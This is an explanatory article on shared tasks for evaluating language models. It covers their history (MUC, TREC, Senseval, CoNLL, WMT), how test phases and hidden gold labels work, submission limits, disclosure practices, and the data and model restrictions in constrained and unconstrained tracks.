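# Shared tasks for evaluating language models: phases, open-data rules and submission limits

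## What is a shared task?

A shared task is an event in which many teams build systems for the same problem and the organisers score them all on the same test data. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science concerned with human language, have run shared tasks since the late 1980s and now use them to evaluate systems built on language models. Elstner, Hanle and colleagues (2024), in *Classification of Shared Tasks Used in Teaching*, describe the format as a blinded experiment in which researchers submit working solutions to a given task and the organisers evaluate them side by side. The name varies with the research area. Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks*, treat "challenge", "benchmark" and "evaluation campaign" as synonyms. They also counted 67 shared tasks at three NLP conferences in 2020.

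Suppose that some organisers want to find out how well software can detect hallucinations, the false or unsupported statements that a language model presents as fact. They first write a problem statement, which specifies what a system receives (a question and a chatbot's answer), what it must return (the label "hallucinated" or "not hallucinated") and how to choose between the two labels. They then collect 1,000 answers and ask people to label each one. These human labels, called gold labels, are the reference for scoring. The teams get the 1,000 answers without the labels, plus a separate batch of labelled answers for building their systems. Before a deadline, each team submits a file with its own 1,000 labels, called a run. The organisers score every run with the same program, publish the results in a table and usually hold a workshop where the teams explain how their systems worked.

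Most of these parts guard against a particular way of getting a misleading result. Teams that could see the gold labels could copy them or adjust their systems until the outputs matched. If each team computed its own score, small differences in method would affect the comparison. Koehn and Monz (2006) dealt with this problem in the translation task they report in *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages*. They used BLEU, an automatic score that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. BLEU changes with the way a program splits text into words, so they re-split every submission with their own program before scoring it. Without a common deadline, a team could wait for the others' results and build its system with knowledge that the others lacked.

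### Systems, data and scores

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it write, answer questions and sort texts into classes. A team in the hallucination task could use one in several ways. In prompting, the team gives the model an instruction in ordinary words, perhaps with a few worked examples, and leaves the model unchanged. In fine-tuning, the team trains the model further on labelled examples, which adjusts its parameters to suit the task. In retrieval, a program looks up relevant passages, say in an encyclopedia, and adds them to the prompt so that the model can compare the chatbot's answer with them. Many teams combine these methods and add code to tidy the output. The organisers score the combination as one system.

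Palmer and Finin (1989), in *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems*, call this kind of test a black-box evaluation, because the evaluator looks only at the system's inputs and outputs. A glass-box evaluation examines the components inside. Users care about the black-box score, but researchers cannot tell from it whether the model, the prompt or the search step was responsible for the result.

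The data come in up to three portions. Teams fit their systems to the training data. They use the development data to check progress and to choose between variants, such as two prompts. The final ranking is based on results on the test data. A team that prompts a model may need no training data, but it still needs development data to compare prompts.

A metric turns a run into a number. The simplest is accuracy, the share of labels that match the gold labels. Two others are older than most shared tasks and still common:

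precision = correct detections / all detections made

recall = correct detections / all cases that were there to detect

If 300 of the 1,000 test answers contain a hallucination and a system flags 250 answers, 200 of them correctly, its precision is 200/250, or 80%, and its recall is 200/300, or about 67%. It raises 50 false alarms and misses 100 hallucinations, so its accuracy is 85%. Organisers who want a single figure often use the harmonic mean of precision and recall, known as the F-score or F1, which is about 73% here.

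Whether 85% accuracy is good depends on how well a crude method would do. A program that labelled every answer "not hallucinated" would score 70% on this test without detecting any hallucinations. A system used for comparison in this way is called a baseline. Organisers commonly supply one, either a trivial rule or a reasonably good working system.

Overfitting and contamination can both inflate a system's score. A system overfits when it learns accidental patterns in the data that the team used to build it, so it does worse on new data of the same kind. For example, if every hallucinated answer in the training portion happened to be long, a system might learn to flag long answers. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It is a particular worry with language models because their training text includes much of the public web.

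A score should have both validity and comparability, which are separate properties. Validity is the degree to which the score supports the conclusion people draw from it. Comparability is the degree to which a difference between two scores reflects the systems rather than the conditions of testing. A shared task can have one without the other. For example, if the people who labelled the 1,000 answers misunderstood what a hallucination is, every team faces the same faulty test, so their scores are comparable but the ranking is weak evidence of how well the systems detect hallucinations.

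Koehn and Monz's translation task illustrates a limit on validity. The teams had trained their systems on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, and most of the test came from the same source. At a late stage, the organisers added 1,064 sentences from newspaper-style editorials without telling the teams. The average BLEU score fell from 26.63 on the parliamentary text to 20.37 on the editorials, and human judges gave lower marks too. The only system that did not do considerably worse was a commercial product from Systran, which nobody had tuned to Europarl. This suggests that the editorials were not simply harder to translate, and that much of the other systems' success was specific to parliamentary language. The first score may be a sound measure of how well the systems translate parliamentary debates, but it is a poor guide to translation in general.

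### Benchmarks and leaderboards

A shared task differs from a static benchmark, although some researchers use the terms interchangeably. In the narrower sense, a benchmark is a published dataset with its answers and usually a recommended metric, and anyone can score a system on it at any time. An early one for search engines was the Cranfield collection, which Cyril Cleverdon built in the 1960s from 1,400 abstracts of aerospace articles. Soboroff writes in *Shared Data and Community Evaluations* that it caused a sensation because researchers at last had something in common to measure against.

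A common dataset was not enough to make results comparable. Some thirty years into this line of work, Harman observed in *Overview of the First Text Retrieval Conference (TREC-1)* that some groups had used the same collections, but there had been no concerted effort to use the same evaluation techniques and compare results across systems. When groups score themselves, each one decides which part of the data to use, which metric to report and how many attempts to make before reporting a result, and it can look at the answers.

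A dataset also becomes less useful as a test the more it is used. Senseval, held in 1998, evaluated programs that work out which dictionary meaning a word has in a given sentence. A suitable body of text with meanings already marked was available, but the organisers rejected it, partly because the field already used it so widely that it could not supply "unseen" data, as Kilgarriff and Rosenzweig (2000) explain in *English Senseval*. A benchmark can tolerate familiar data for a while, but a shared task can't, because its purpose is to test systems blind.

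A permanent leaderboard is somewhere between the two. It is a public ranking, usually on a website, that accepts new entries indefinitely. Its operators may keep the gold labels hidden and score entries themselves, as in a shared task, but there is no closing date. A team that enters in the third year can study everything earlier entrants published and build on a model that did not exist when they competed, so a gap between two entries may reflect little more than their dates. A shared task compares systems that teams built over the same months, on data that was new to all of them. However, its results only describe the field as it stood at the deadline, and later teams can only use the test data as a benchmark, if the organisers release it.

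### How the format arose

Palmer and Finin's report on a December 1988 workshop describes the problem that shared tasks were meant to solve. The few working language systems of the time did very different jobs, and researchers had hardly any agreed training or test sets. Even groups that measured their own work could often discuss a system only "in isolation", comparing its current performance with its past performance rather than with other groups' systems.

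The hallucination example shows why such figures could not be compared directly. Suppose two laboratories test their detectors separately, outside a shared task. One reports 85% accuracy on its own 1,000 answers, of which 30% contain a hallucination. The other reports 80% on a different 1,000, of which 50% do. The do-nothing baseline reaches 70% on the first set and 50% on the second, so the second laboratory may well have the better detector. To find out, both systems would have to be run on the same answers.

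The Message Understanding Conferences (MUC) did more than any other series to establish the format in language processing. A US Navy research centre organised them with support from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The first, in 1987, was exploratory. Each group designed its own format for recording the information in naval messages, and Grishman and Sundheim recount in *Message Understanding Conference* that there was no formal evaluation. At the second, in 1989, all participants had to fill in the same template for each event in a message, with ten slots for details such as its type, agent, time and place. That conference also produced a way to apply precision and recall to the filled slots. From then on, groups received sample messages and instructions, built a system, ran it unchanged on new messages shortly before the meeting, and had its output scored against an answer key that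 people had prepared by hand. Only groups that took part in the test could attend the conference.

According to a conference abstract published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), DARPA began using "common task" evaluation in 1987 to guard against fraud, and the practice proved unexpectedly good at getting research groups to exchange technical ideas.

It also had drawbacks, which appeared early. For the fifth MUC, in 1993, most participants spent six months on templates with dozens of slots, and the best overall result was 57% recall and 64% precision. Much of the effort was specific to those templates, and Grishman and Sundheim write that it was unclear how far the underlying technology had advanced. The sixth conference therefore added simpler tasks with wider uses. In one, systems had to find the names of people, organisations and places. The best system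 reached 96% recall and 97% precision, though only on articles from the *Wall Street Journal*.

Other fields took up the idea. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched in 1992, tested 25 search systems on about two gigabytes of documents, a huge amount at the time. Harman stated that the purpose was to compare a far wider range of techniques than a single group could try, not to show that any one system was superior.

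Senseval followed in 1998, with seventeen systems labelling 8,448 uses of English words. Most of them did worse than the baseline for their type, a simple method that picks the dictionary sense whose definition and examples share the most words with the surrounding sentence. This result might have stayed hidden for years if each team had tested only its own system. Kilgarriff and Rosenzweig could make the comparison with some confidence because they had checked the gold labels. When new lexicographers relabelled four of the words, their labels matched the originals in 95% of cases. The first three Senseval workshops concentrated on word meanings. From the fourth, in 2007, the series also covered other problems of meaning and took the name SemEval (2010).

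CoNLL, a conference on machine learning for language, has run a shared task with most of its meetings since 1999. CoNLL's *previous tasks* lists them, from noun phrase bracketing in 1999 to the BabyLM Challenge, on language models, in 2023. The machine translation series now known as WMT dates from a 2006 workshop, where Koehn and Monz ran a follow-up to the task they had organised the year before. Fourteen teams took part in the 2006 task. The organisers gave each team a training set, a language model and a complete translation system to start from, both to make results comparable and to help newcomers take part.

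### What the organisers have to decide

*Sharing Is Caring* (Nissim, Abzianidze and colleagues, 2017), a review of about 100 shared tasks from 2014 to 2016, notes that their conventions developed piecemeal and that no consistent framework exists. It also describes a tension between competition, which organisers use to attract teams, and the aim of advancing research, since a rule that makes the contest fairer may slow the research down. Organisers therefore have to choose the rules for each event, and three of these choices most directly affect validity and comparability.

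Organisers must decide what to hide from participants and until when. They can hide more than the gold labels. At the sixth MUC, the organisers kept the subject of the main task, changes in company management, secret until about four weeks before they released the test data, so that the scores would reflect how quickly a team could adapt its system to a new subject. At TREC-1, groups simulating a standing search on incoming documents had to submit their queries before they saw the test documents.

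Shared tasks also set rules on what data teams may use. Koehn and Monz's *Shared Task* (2006), the call for participation in a translation task, offered fixed training data but also welcomed teams that brought their own, provided that they reported the differences. The organisers reserved the right to split the results into separate tracks according to resources. A stricter rule would have made it easier to credit a better score to a better method, but it would have excluded systems that people might want to use.

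Finally, organisers decide how often a team may submit. TREC-1 allowed each group one or two sets of results per search topic. If a team in the hallucination task could submit a hundred runs and see each score, it could report the one that scored highest by luck, and its published score would rise even if its detector had not improved. This is called adaptive overfitting, and organisers usually guard against it by limiting submissions.

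## What happens in each phase, and what has to be reported?

Organisers divide a shared task into phases mainly to control what teams can see at each point. In *Ethical Considerations in NLP Shared Tasks*, Parra Escartín, Reijers and colleagues (2017) give the traditional order as training, dry run, evaluation and adjudication. During adjudication, teams report any problems they noticed and confirm the results. The 2026 tasks described below roughly follow this order, but teams get longer to practise and a final period for writing up their systems.

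| Step | What participants have | What organisers hold | Error that the separation prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial data | A few labelled examples | The rest of the dataset | Teams misread the task or the file format |
| Training and development | Labelled data, usually a scorer and baselines | Test inputs and gold labels | Teams fit their systems to the test items |
| Test phase | Test inputs without labels | Gold labels and incoming runs | Teams copy the answers or tune towards them |
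| Human judging | Nothing new | Outputs, ideally shown to judges without team names | Judges favour a team they know |
| Results and post-evaluation | Scores, rankings and each other's papers | Often still the gold labels | Teams borrow from rivals before the deadline |

### From trial data to results

Trial data may contain only a few dozen examples. That is too few to train on, but teams can use them to check that their programs read the files correctly, and the organisers can still reword unclear instructions before anyone has spent months on the task.

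SHROOM-Visions 2026 resembled the hypothetical hallucination task in the previous section, except that systems had to check what a model had written about an image. Systems estimated the probability that each character of the text belonged to a hallucination, and sorted each suspect passage into one of five types, such as miscounted objects or misread lettering. The training phase opened on 10 May 2026 (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*). Teams received about 15,000 annotated samples in Chinese, English, French and Italian, together with the organisers' scoring program, a format checker and two baselines, one of which marked nothing as hallucinated. Teams could use the scoring program to measure their progress by the same method as the final ranking. The organisers split the data only into training and test portions, so a team that wanted a development set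 had to hold back some of its training samples.

The evaluation phase ended on 31 July. Teams ran their systems on a hidden test set of about 4,800 samples, 1,200 per language, and submitted predictions. The organisers withheld the labels throughout but offered diagnostic analyses on request. These help teams understand their mistakes but also reveal a little about the hidden labels, so they are safer after the deadline. Vázquez and colleagues list leakage and overfitting among the risks of a fixed test set, even when its annotations are private. System papers were due ten days later, on 10 August, which gave teams enough time to describe their systems but hardly enough to study their failures thoroughly.

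CRAC (2026) separated the phases more strictly. The task was coreference, or working out which expressions in a text refer to the same thing ("Beethoven", "the German composer", "he"), in 19 languages. The development phase ran from 28 January to 3 March and the evaluation phase from 4 to 22 March. Teams could download the test inputs only when the evaluation phase began, and they were not allowed to train on them. This ban makes sense because, even without labels, a model can adapt to the names and vocabulary of particular documents, and that gain would disappear on other texts. The gold labels stayed inside Codabench, a website that runs the organisers' scorer on each submission and returns the result.

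CRAC's organisers also replaced the hand-made grammatical analyses in some of the source collections with the output of an automatic parser. This brought the test closer to real use, since ordinary users of a coreference system wouldn't have hand-made analyses. The organisers reserved the right to add surprise test sets, possibly in languages absent from the training data, and to announce them only at the start of the evaluation phase. Good results on those sets would show that a system had learned something about coreference in general.

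During development, CRAC encouraged teams to practise submitting, which serves the same purpose as the old dry run. A team that has already uploaded a valid file in February is unlikely to lose its entry to a misnamed file in March. In the evaluation phase, the organisers capped the number of attempts and told teams to use repeats only to fix unexpected problems, never to tune settings against the displayed scores. The organisers have to trust teams not to tune, because they may not be able to tell a corrected file from a retuned system.

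When people judge the outputs, they do so between the submission deadline and the release of results. For its 2026 general translation task, WMT (2026) released the test data on 18 June and set the submission deadline for 2 July. Human judges were then to assess every team's primary submission, except obviously broken ones. The organisers decided not to publish a preliminary ranking based on automatic scores, or to use those scores to drop weak systems before human judging. Both decisions protect validity. An automatic metric may undervalue a good translation that is worded unusually, and if the metric is used as a filter, the judges can't correct the error.

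CRAC's participants agreed in advance that the organisers could withhold a score if they judged a submission erroneous or deceptive. By 29 March, teams also had to fill in a questionnaire about their systems and submit their best system's output on the development data. The organisers later published those outputs. Because the development labels were already public, other researchers could study each system's errors in detail while the test labels stayed secret.

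### When the development data do not match the test

Development scores predict test scores only if the two datasets are alike and the organisers score them in the same way. Organisers sometimes make the datasets differ on purpose. In SHROOM-Visions, all the training samples came from vision-language models, but about a third of the test consisted of text into which people had deliberately written errors. These human-written items were included to expose detectors that had learned patterns specific to the five models behind the training data and might fail on anything else. They changed the order of the systems only modestly. Vázquez and colleagues compared rankings on the human-written items with rankings on model outputs that a language model had preselected for a balanced mix of labels, and found rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. Correlations with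 rankings on randomly chosen model outputs were lower, from 0.58 to 0.91, so how organisers sample the test items can matter as much as who wrote them.

Test data from a different source had a harsher effect on one team in 2015. That year's CoNLL task was on discourse parsing, in which a system finds the relations between parts of a text, such as cause or contrast, and the words that signal them, such as "because". The training and development data came from the *Wall Street Journal*. For the official ranking, Xue, Ng and colleagues annotated about 30,000 words of Wikinews, a news site written by volunteers (*The CoNLL-2015 Shared Task on Shallow Discourse Parsing*, 2015). They also scored every system on a standard *Journal* test set, so readers can compare results on the two sources. The system from the Japanese company NTT came second on the development data, third on the *Journal* test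 set and eighth on Wikinews.

Xue and colleagues link the fall to NTT's hand-written rules for finding the two parts of a relation, which may have been fitted too closely to one newspaper. Their component scores also point to a weakness in finding signalling words. NTT's system found 87% of these words in the newspaper test but only 35% in Wikinews, while most other teams' figures for this step fell by a few points at most. A ranking based only on the newspaper text would not have shown NTT's fall. The winner, East China Normal University, came first on all three sets, although its overall F1 also fell, from 38% on the development data to 30% on the newspaper test and 24% on Wikinews.

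Changing the metric between phases is harder to defend. In SemEval-2026 Task 5, systems read a short story containing an ambiguous word and rated how plausible a given meaning was on a scale from 1 to 5. *SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026), one team's system paper, lists 2,322 stories for training, 600 for development and 942 for testing. SemEval's call for participation had announced two measures. One was the correlation between the system's ratings and the average human rating. The other was accuracy within one standard deviation, the share of predictions that fell within the normal spread of human answers. On 9 January 2026, the day the evaluation phase opened, Gehring (2026) told participants in the message *Evaluation Phase Starting Now* that the deciding metric had changed to the average of the two.

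The two measures reward different behaviour. A system that rates every story one point too high orders them all correctly and gets a perfect rank correlation, but many of its ratings may be outside the human range. Suppose system A has a correlation of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.66, and system B has 0.74 and 0.82. A wins on correlation alone, but B wins on the average of the two measures, by 0.78 to 0.73. A team that had spent the autumn choosing between two such designs could have dropped the one that would have won. The damage was probably limited, since everybody heard the news at once and had until the end of January to adjust. The final scores are still comparable in that one formula produced them all, but the ranking partly reflects how quickly teams could retune. CRAC avoided this problem by guaranteeing that its scorer would work identically from the start of development to the end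 of evaluation.

### Submitting outputs or software

In most shared tasks, a team downloads the test inputs, runs its system on its own computers and uploads a file of outputs. Hanbury, Müller and colleagues call this the data-to-algorithms approach in *Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2018). Organisers like it because they need only a website and a scoring program, whether teams run their systems on a laptop or in a data centre.

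But only the team can check how it produced the file. Someone could have corrected doubtful answers by hand, read the test inputs and written rules to suit them, or run a different version of the system from the one in the paper. Even an honest team may be unable to repeat its result a year later, after the student who wrote the code has left. Hanbury and colleagues also object that the organisers have to publish the test inputs, which makes them harder to reuse as unseen data.

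Alternatively, teams submit a working program, and the organisers run it on test inputs that the teams never see. Hanbury and colleagues call this evaluation as a service. Some fields adopted it out of necessity. For example, organisers of music-retrieval evaluations may not distribute copyrighted recordings, and hospitals can rarely share patient scans. In language processing, the main motives were secrecy and repeatability.

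TIRA, a web platform that has hosted such tasks since 2012, gives each team a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer reached over the internet. The team installs its system there and can test it on the training data. For the real test, TIRA copies the virtual machine into a sealed environment without internet access and runs the system on the hidden inputs. It then saves the output and deletes the copy, along with any test data the system might have stored. A separate program scores the output.

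Before CoNLL moved to TIRA in 2015, the organisers of its yearly tasks collected only outputs. The teams kept their software, which became harder to find each year. In 2015, sixteen teams from three continents installed their parsers on TIRA and never saw the test texts. Xue and colleagues could reproduce all the teams' results with one click, and they archived the programs and trained models so that other researchers could get a copy if the team agreed. PAN, a series of tasks on detecting plagiarism and identifying authors, had collected more than 150 programs in the same way by the time Hanbury and colleagues surveyed the field. When someone creates a better test set, the organisers can run every archived system on it, which they couldn't do with only the old outputs.

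Hanbury and colleagues argue that the move did not reduce participation in the CoNLL task, and that submitting software on TIRA puts no significant burden on anyone. But two of them are TIRA developers, and one year's turnout is weak evidence because CoNLL changes its topic regularly and some topics attract more teams than others. *The Information Retrieval Experiment Platform* (2023) later reported that 171 teams registered for two SemEval tasks on a rebuilt version of TIRA, and 71 of them produced 647 runs by submitting software. Nobody can tell how many of the other 100 teams gave up because of the platform without knowing the drop-out rate in similar tasks that accept output files.

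Language models have made both approaches more awkward. *The Information Retrieval Experiment Platform* argues that hidden test data are now indispensable, because developers train models on practically every set of gold labels they can find. Modern systems are also much harder to hand over. Most of the 2015 parsers used small statistical classifiers. One SHROOM-Visions team used an open model with 72 billion parameters, which takes up about 144 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, and another built its system on Claude Haiku 4.5, a closed model that Anthropic runs on its own servers. A program that has to call Anthropic can't work without internet access. If the organisers open a connection, the test inputs leave the sealed environment, and the result is repeatable only while the company keeps that version of the model available. Requiring teams to submit software would therefore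 exclude many of the systems people use, or force organisers to accept weaker secrecy.

### What teams disclose

When organisers receive only output files, a team's written description is the main evidence of how its system worked. Teams usually provide this in a system paper, a short article for the workshop proceedings that covers the method, the data and the results. The organisers then compare the entries in an overview paper. A system without a paper still counts in the ranking, but readers learn little from its score.

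Of the 27 teams in SHROOM-Visions, 20 wrote a system paper. Risotto_AI_Funghi, one of the closest rivals to the leading system in Italian and Chinese, did not. The overview describes its method in one line, as a committee of judging models combined with probes of a model's internal activity, which is too little detail to rebuild the system. In the 2015 CoNLL task, two of the sixteen teams submitted no paper, including the one that finished seventh. SHROOM-Visions also accepted a paper that criticised the metrics and described no system, which can be more useful to the next organisers than another mid-ranked entry. In it, Harish examined how much credit the metrics give for predicting that a text contains no hallucination.

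Nissim and colleagues reviewed about 100 shared tasks and found that around 9% of teams published no description of their work. Companies took part in about 20% of teams. Of the teams made up entirely of companies, 97% submitted a paper, compared with 90% of teams without a company. These figures don't measure how much the papers revealed. In a separate survey, Parra Escartín and colleagues received comments that industry and government teams tended to be less open about their methods.

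That survey is the broadest evidence on what people in the field think about these matters. It ran from April to June 2017, but its report appeared only in 2021. It had 30 questions and received 175 responses. Eight respondents did not know what a shared task was, which left 167 for analysis. Of these, 138 had taken part in a shared task and 65 had organised one. Most answers were on a four-point scale from "never" to "always" or from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

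Almost all respondents supported openness in principle. Only four leaned against public descriptions of the participating systems, 83% strongly agreed that organisers should release the data afterwards, and 85% strongly agreed that organisers should state the metrics in the first announcement. Several complained that organisers had changed the metric halfway through. In practice, however, 70% of participants admitted that they tended to report positive rather than negative results, and 66% admitted that they tuned their systems to the metric rather than to any real use. Sixty-four per cent saw a lack of replicability in some tasks. Some blamed the four-page limit on system papers, which leaves little room for the settings another researcher would need.

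Parra Escartín and colleagues recruited respondents through mailing lists and social media, so people with strong views may be overrepresented in these percentages. The scale had no "not sure" option, and the comments show that some respondents guessed. The answers also predate large language models, and teams now have new things to disclose, such as prompts and the exact version of a commercial model. The admissions about positive results and tuning are more convincing than the complaints, because respondents had little reason to invent faults of their own.

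### Does competition get in the way?

Parra Escartín, Reijers and colleagues had set out reasons for concern shortly before the survey. They drew on studies of other sciences, including genetics, in which growing competition for funding and publications had made researchers more secretive. Shared tasks are competitions, and a high rank can help a team win grants. They therefore expected some teams to describe their methods vaguely, leave out what failed, or withdraw if they were likely to come last. They also worried about organisers who enter their own tasks and rich laboratories that can outspend the rest. They wrote that they knew of no case in which a team had abused the field's trust. They proposed a common framework with a checklist on which organisers would state, for instance, whether they or their annotators were competing. They also suggested that organisers publish the lower half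 of the ranking without names.

Nissim and colleagues replied later the same year that most of this mattered only where it slowed research down. They thought a fair contest was desirable but secondary, and that some inequality was unavoidable. They wanted organisers to reward sharing instead. Teams in the main competition could use any code, data or models, provided that others could obtain them freely afterwards. Companies that wanted to keep their work secret could enter a separate competition. Organisers would ask every team what had not worked, perhaps in an online form, and reviewers would accept a system paper only if it was clear and complete.

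The two sides agree about secrecy and negative results, and differ mainly over what a ranking is for. If its purpose is to spread good methods, Nissim and colleagues have the stronger case, since a team that wins with superior resources still helps everyone by sharing them. But they concede that sharing does not give teams equal access in the current round. This makes it hard to tell from this year's ranking which method is better, because part of the gap between two systems may come from the teams' budgets. In the survey, 81% agreed that well-resourced groups have an unfair advantage.

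About 60% of respondents leaned towards allowing organisers to compete in their own tasks, and 40% leaned against it. Supporters pointed out that a ban might discourage people from organising tasks at all, and Parra Escartín, Reijers and colleagues had noted that, for a language with few researchers, the organisers may be among the only possible entrants. Opponents said that organisers know the data too well and should supply an unranked baseline instead.

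The figures in Nissim and colleagues' review give some support to the opponents. They expressed each team's place as

normalised rank = (rank − 1) / (number of teams − 1)

so that the winner gets 0 and the last team gets 1. Organisers' own teams averaged 0.08, compared with 0.52 for teams without a company. Nissim and colleagues suggest that small fields may explain this, as organisers competed in tasks with only 3.5 teams on average. Yet a team placed at random would average 0.5 in a field of any size above one, because the formula already allows for the number of teams. Weak opposition could still account for the result, and so could the organisers' expertise in a problem they chose themselves. The review cannot separate these causes from early access to the data. It does show that organisers who enter usually win or come close, which is a good reason for them to disclose it, as both sides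 recommend.

There is less evidence on withdrawal. Teams that pull out do not appear in the published results, so Nissim and colleagues could not count them. Five of the survey's respondents had pulled out of a task, and they said this was for reasons such as poor documentation, an unexpected workload and a system that was not ready in time. None mentioned fear of a low rank, but five people are too few to settle the matter, and not everyone would admit to this motive. Dušek and colleagues nevertheless tried the proposed remedy in a task cited by Parra Escartín and colleagues, letting teams in the lower half withdraw or anonymise their results. This makes it less embarrassing to finish an experiment that is going badly, but if weak systems are anonymised or withdrawn, readers may no longer be able to tell which methods failed.

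WMT requires more disclosure as a condition of entry than most shared tasks do. For the 2026 task, it replaced the required abstract with a model card poll, and it accepts only systems whose teams complete the poll. A model card is a structured summary of a model, typically covering its size, training data and intended use. Every participant must also submit a system paper that names the tools and training sets and explains how the method differs from the usual one. The paper's title must include the system's name so that readers can match it to the ranking. Teams in the constrained track have to publish their model's weights, the numerical values set during training, so that others can run the model. In the other track, the organisers rely on what teams tell them, and a team that builds on a closed commercial model may not know what that model was trained on.

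## Which data and models may participants use?

A score is easier to interpret if the organisers limit the data and models a team can use. Many shared tasks therefore have a closed or constrained track, which restricts data, models or both, and an open or unconstrained track, which has few or no restrictions. These terms can mislead because "closed" can also describe a model. WMT, the machine translation series, calls GPT a closed system because OpenAI keeps its weights secret, and puts it in the unconstrained track for that reason.

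Rules on training data range from requiring a single supplied dataset to allowing any data. Each rule makes something the same for all teams, so the ranking can only reflect differences in what teams can still choose.

| Rule on training data | What readers can learn from the ranking | What they cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Only the supplied data | Which algorithm learns most from this dataset | Whether it would still win with more data |
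| A fixed list of datasets | Who selects, cleans and uses the listed data best | Whether better data exist elsewhere |
| A fixed amount of data | Who makes the best use of a limited quantity | Whether the algorithm or the choice of text decided the result |
| Any public data | Which system is best among those built from shared resources | How much the team owes to its method, and how much to data and computing power |
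| Any data, if disclosed | Which system is best, and roughly what went into it | Whether rivals would match it if they had its private data |
| Anything | Which available system is best | Why it is best |

Rules at the top of the table give the clearest evidence about algorithms. In the British Council's *BEA 2026 Shared Task*, systems predict how difficult an English word is for learners with a given first language. The closed track limits each system to the training data supplied for that language, so a system for one group of learners can't use another group's results. Teams in the open track may combine data. If a new algorithm wins the closed track, better data can't be the reason. It may still do worse than others when more data is allowed, because the algorithm that works best with little data isn't necessarily the one that improves most with more.

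### How WMT gave up its list

The 2006 translation task let teams add their own training data, but WMT's constrained track later limited them to a list of permitted corpora, or text collections. For Czech to Ukrainian alone, the list for the latest round (WMT, 2026) has 22 sets of paired texts, including film subtitles, Bible translations and TED talks, plus ten sets of Ukrainian text. The organisers still label the list "constrained", but teams no longer have to follow it.

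Such a list worked well while teams trained their systems from scratch. Everyone could obtain the same texts, so the winner was the team that had cleaned, combined or learned from them best. Then teams began to build on pretrained models, which others had trained on a huge body of text. Suppose a team takes Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and fine-tunes it only on the listed corpora. The team has kept to the list, but most of the model's ability in Ukrainian comes from text that nobody on the team has seen, because Alibaba published the model's weights but not its training data. To enforce the list, the organisers would have had to ban nearly every model that people now use for translation.

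WMT (2025) announced that it no longer restricted training data. It gave no reason, but this difficulty is the most likely one. It also replaced the earlier constrained, open and closed tracks with a constrained track and an unconstrained track. Constrained systems could use any public training data and any public model with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and teams had to release the finished weights. The unconstrained track had no limits and required only a system paper.

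*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) also counts a system as unconstrained if its training information was not public. Kocmi and colleagues can't have applied this rule to pretraining, because they list Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B as constrained, and the developers of those models have released the weights but not the training texts. In practice, a constrained system needed a public model but not public pretraining text.

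For 2026, WMT lets teams in the constrained track use any data and models as long as they can release their own weights under a licence that allows at least unrestricted non-commercial use. Previously, the condition applied to the data and models they used. A company could therefore now train on a private archive of translations if it is willing to release the resulting weights under such a licence.

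WMT counts all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model towards the limit, although such a model uses only a few of its many subnetworks at a time. DeepSeek-V3, for example, counts as 671 billion parameters, even though only 37 billion are active at any moment. An ensemble, in which several models work together, counts as the sum of its members, so two models of 9 billion parameters each are within the limit but three exceed it.

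The limit of 20 billion parameters applies only to the final model. A team may use a far larger model to build it, for instance through distillation, where the large model translates many sentences and the team trains a small model to imitate it. A university group can still run the final model, since 20 billion parameters take up only about 40 gigabytes. But a team that can afford to run a huge model for weeks has an advantage that isn't reflected in the parameter count.

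The constrained ranking now identifies the best translation model that other researchers can download and run, but it is much less informative about training methods than it was under the list. For example, *8B submission to the WMT26 General MT task* (foksly, 2026) provides the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model that translates English into Russian, Belarusian, Kazakh and other languages, with commands for running it.

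The two tracks had different winners in 2025. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and won in 14 language pairs. The best constrained system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, has 7 billion parameters and finished in the top group of its category in ten pairs. The overall result is more relevant to someone choosing a translation service, while the constrained result is more relevant to a research group looking for a model to build on.

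"Unconstrained" is a looser category for systems that don't meet the constrained rules, and they may have nothing else in common. In 2025 it included Gemini, whose size is undisclosed, and Gemma-3-27B, whose weights anyone can download but which is too large for the constrained track.

The track also affected how the organisers judged a system. They could not afford human judges for every entry, so for each language pair they first chose the eight constrained systems with the best automatic scores, then filled the remaining places, usually up to 18, from both tracks. For English to Egyptian Arabic, human judges evaluated the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya Expanse but not the 32-billion version, which had a better automatic rank but whose official result is based only on automatic metrics. Giving constrained systems priority keeps small open models from being crowded out, but systems in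 the same table may be ranked on different kinds of evidence.

Organisers who want to compare methods can fix the pretrained model instead of the data. WMT's model compression task, which aims to make models smaller and faster while preserving translation quality, does this in one of its two tracks. *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gowda, Gaido and colleagues, 2026) describes a constrained track, in which every team compresses Gemma 3 12B, and an unconstrained track for other models that originally had fewer than 20 billion parameters. Gemma's exact training data isn't known outside Google, but it is the same for every team in the constrained track.

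### BabyLM's data budget

BabyLM is a competition to learn as much as possible from a child-sized amount of text, which is far less than language models usually learn from. Its organisers control the data by requiring teams to train their models from scratch. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) limits the Strict track to 100 million words and Strict-Small to 10 million. A new Multilingual track allows 100 million words of English, Dutch and Chinese in any proportion. Because languages need different amounts of storage to express the same content, the organisers count 100 megabytes of English as equivalent to about 105 of Dutch or 99 of Chinese.

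Teams may replace the supplied corpus with their own, so choosing good text is part of the contest. To keep out outside knowledge, Gul and colleagues count the training text of any tool trained on language toward a team's data limit. For instance, a team can't use a ready-made program that labels nouns and verbs unless that program's training text also fits within the limit. Gul and colleagues also cap the total number of words a model may process, including repetitions, partly because extra computation had raised scores in an earlier round.

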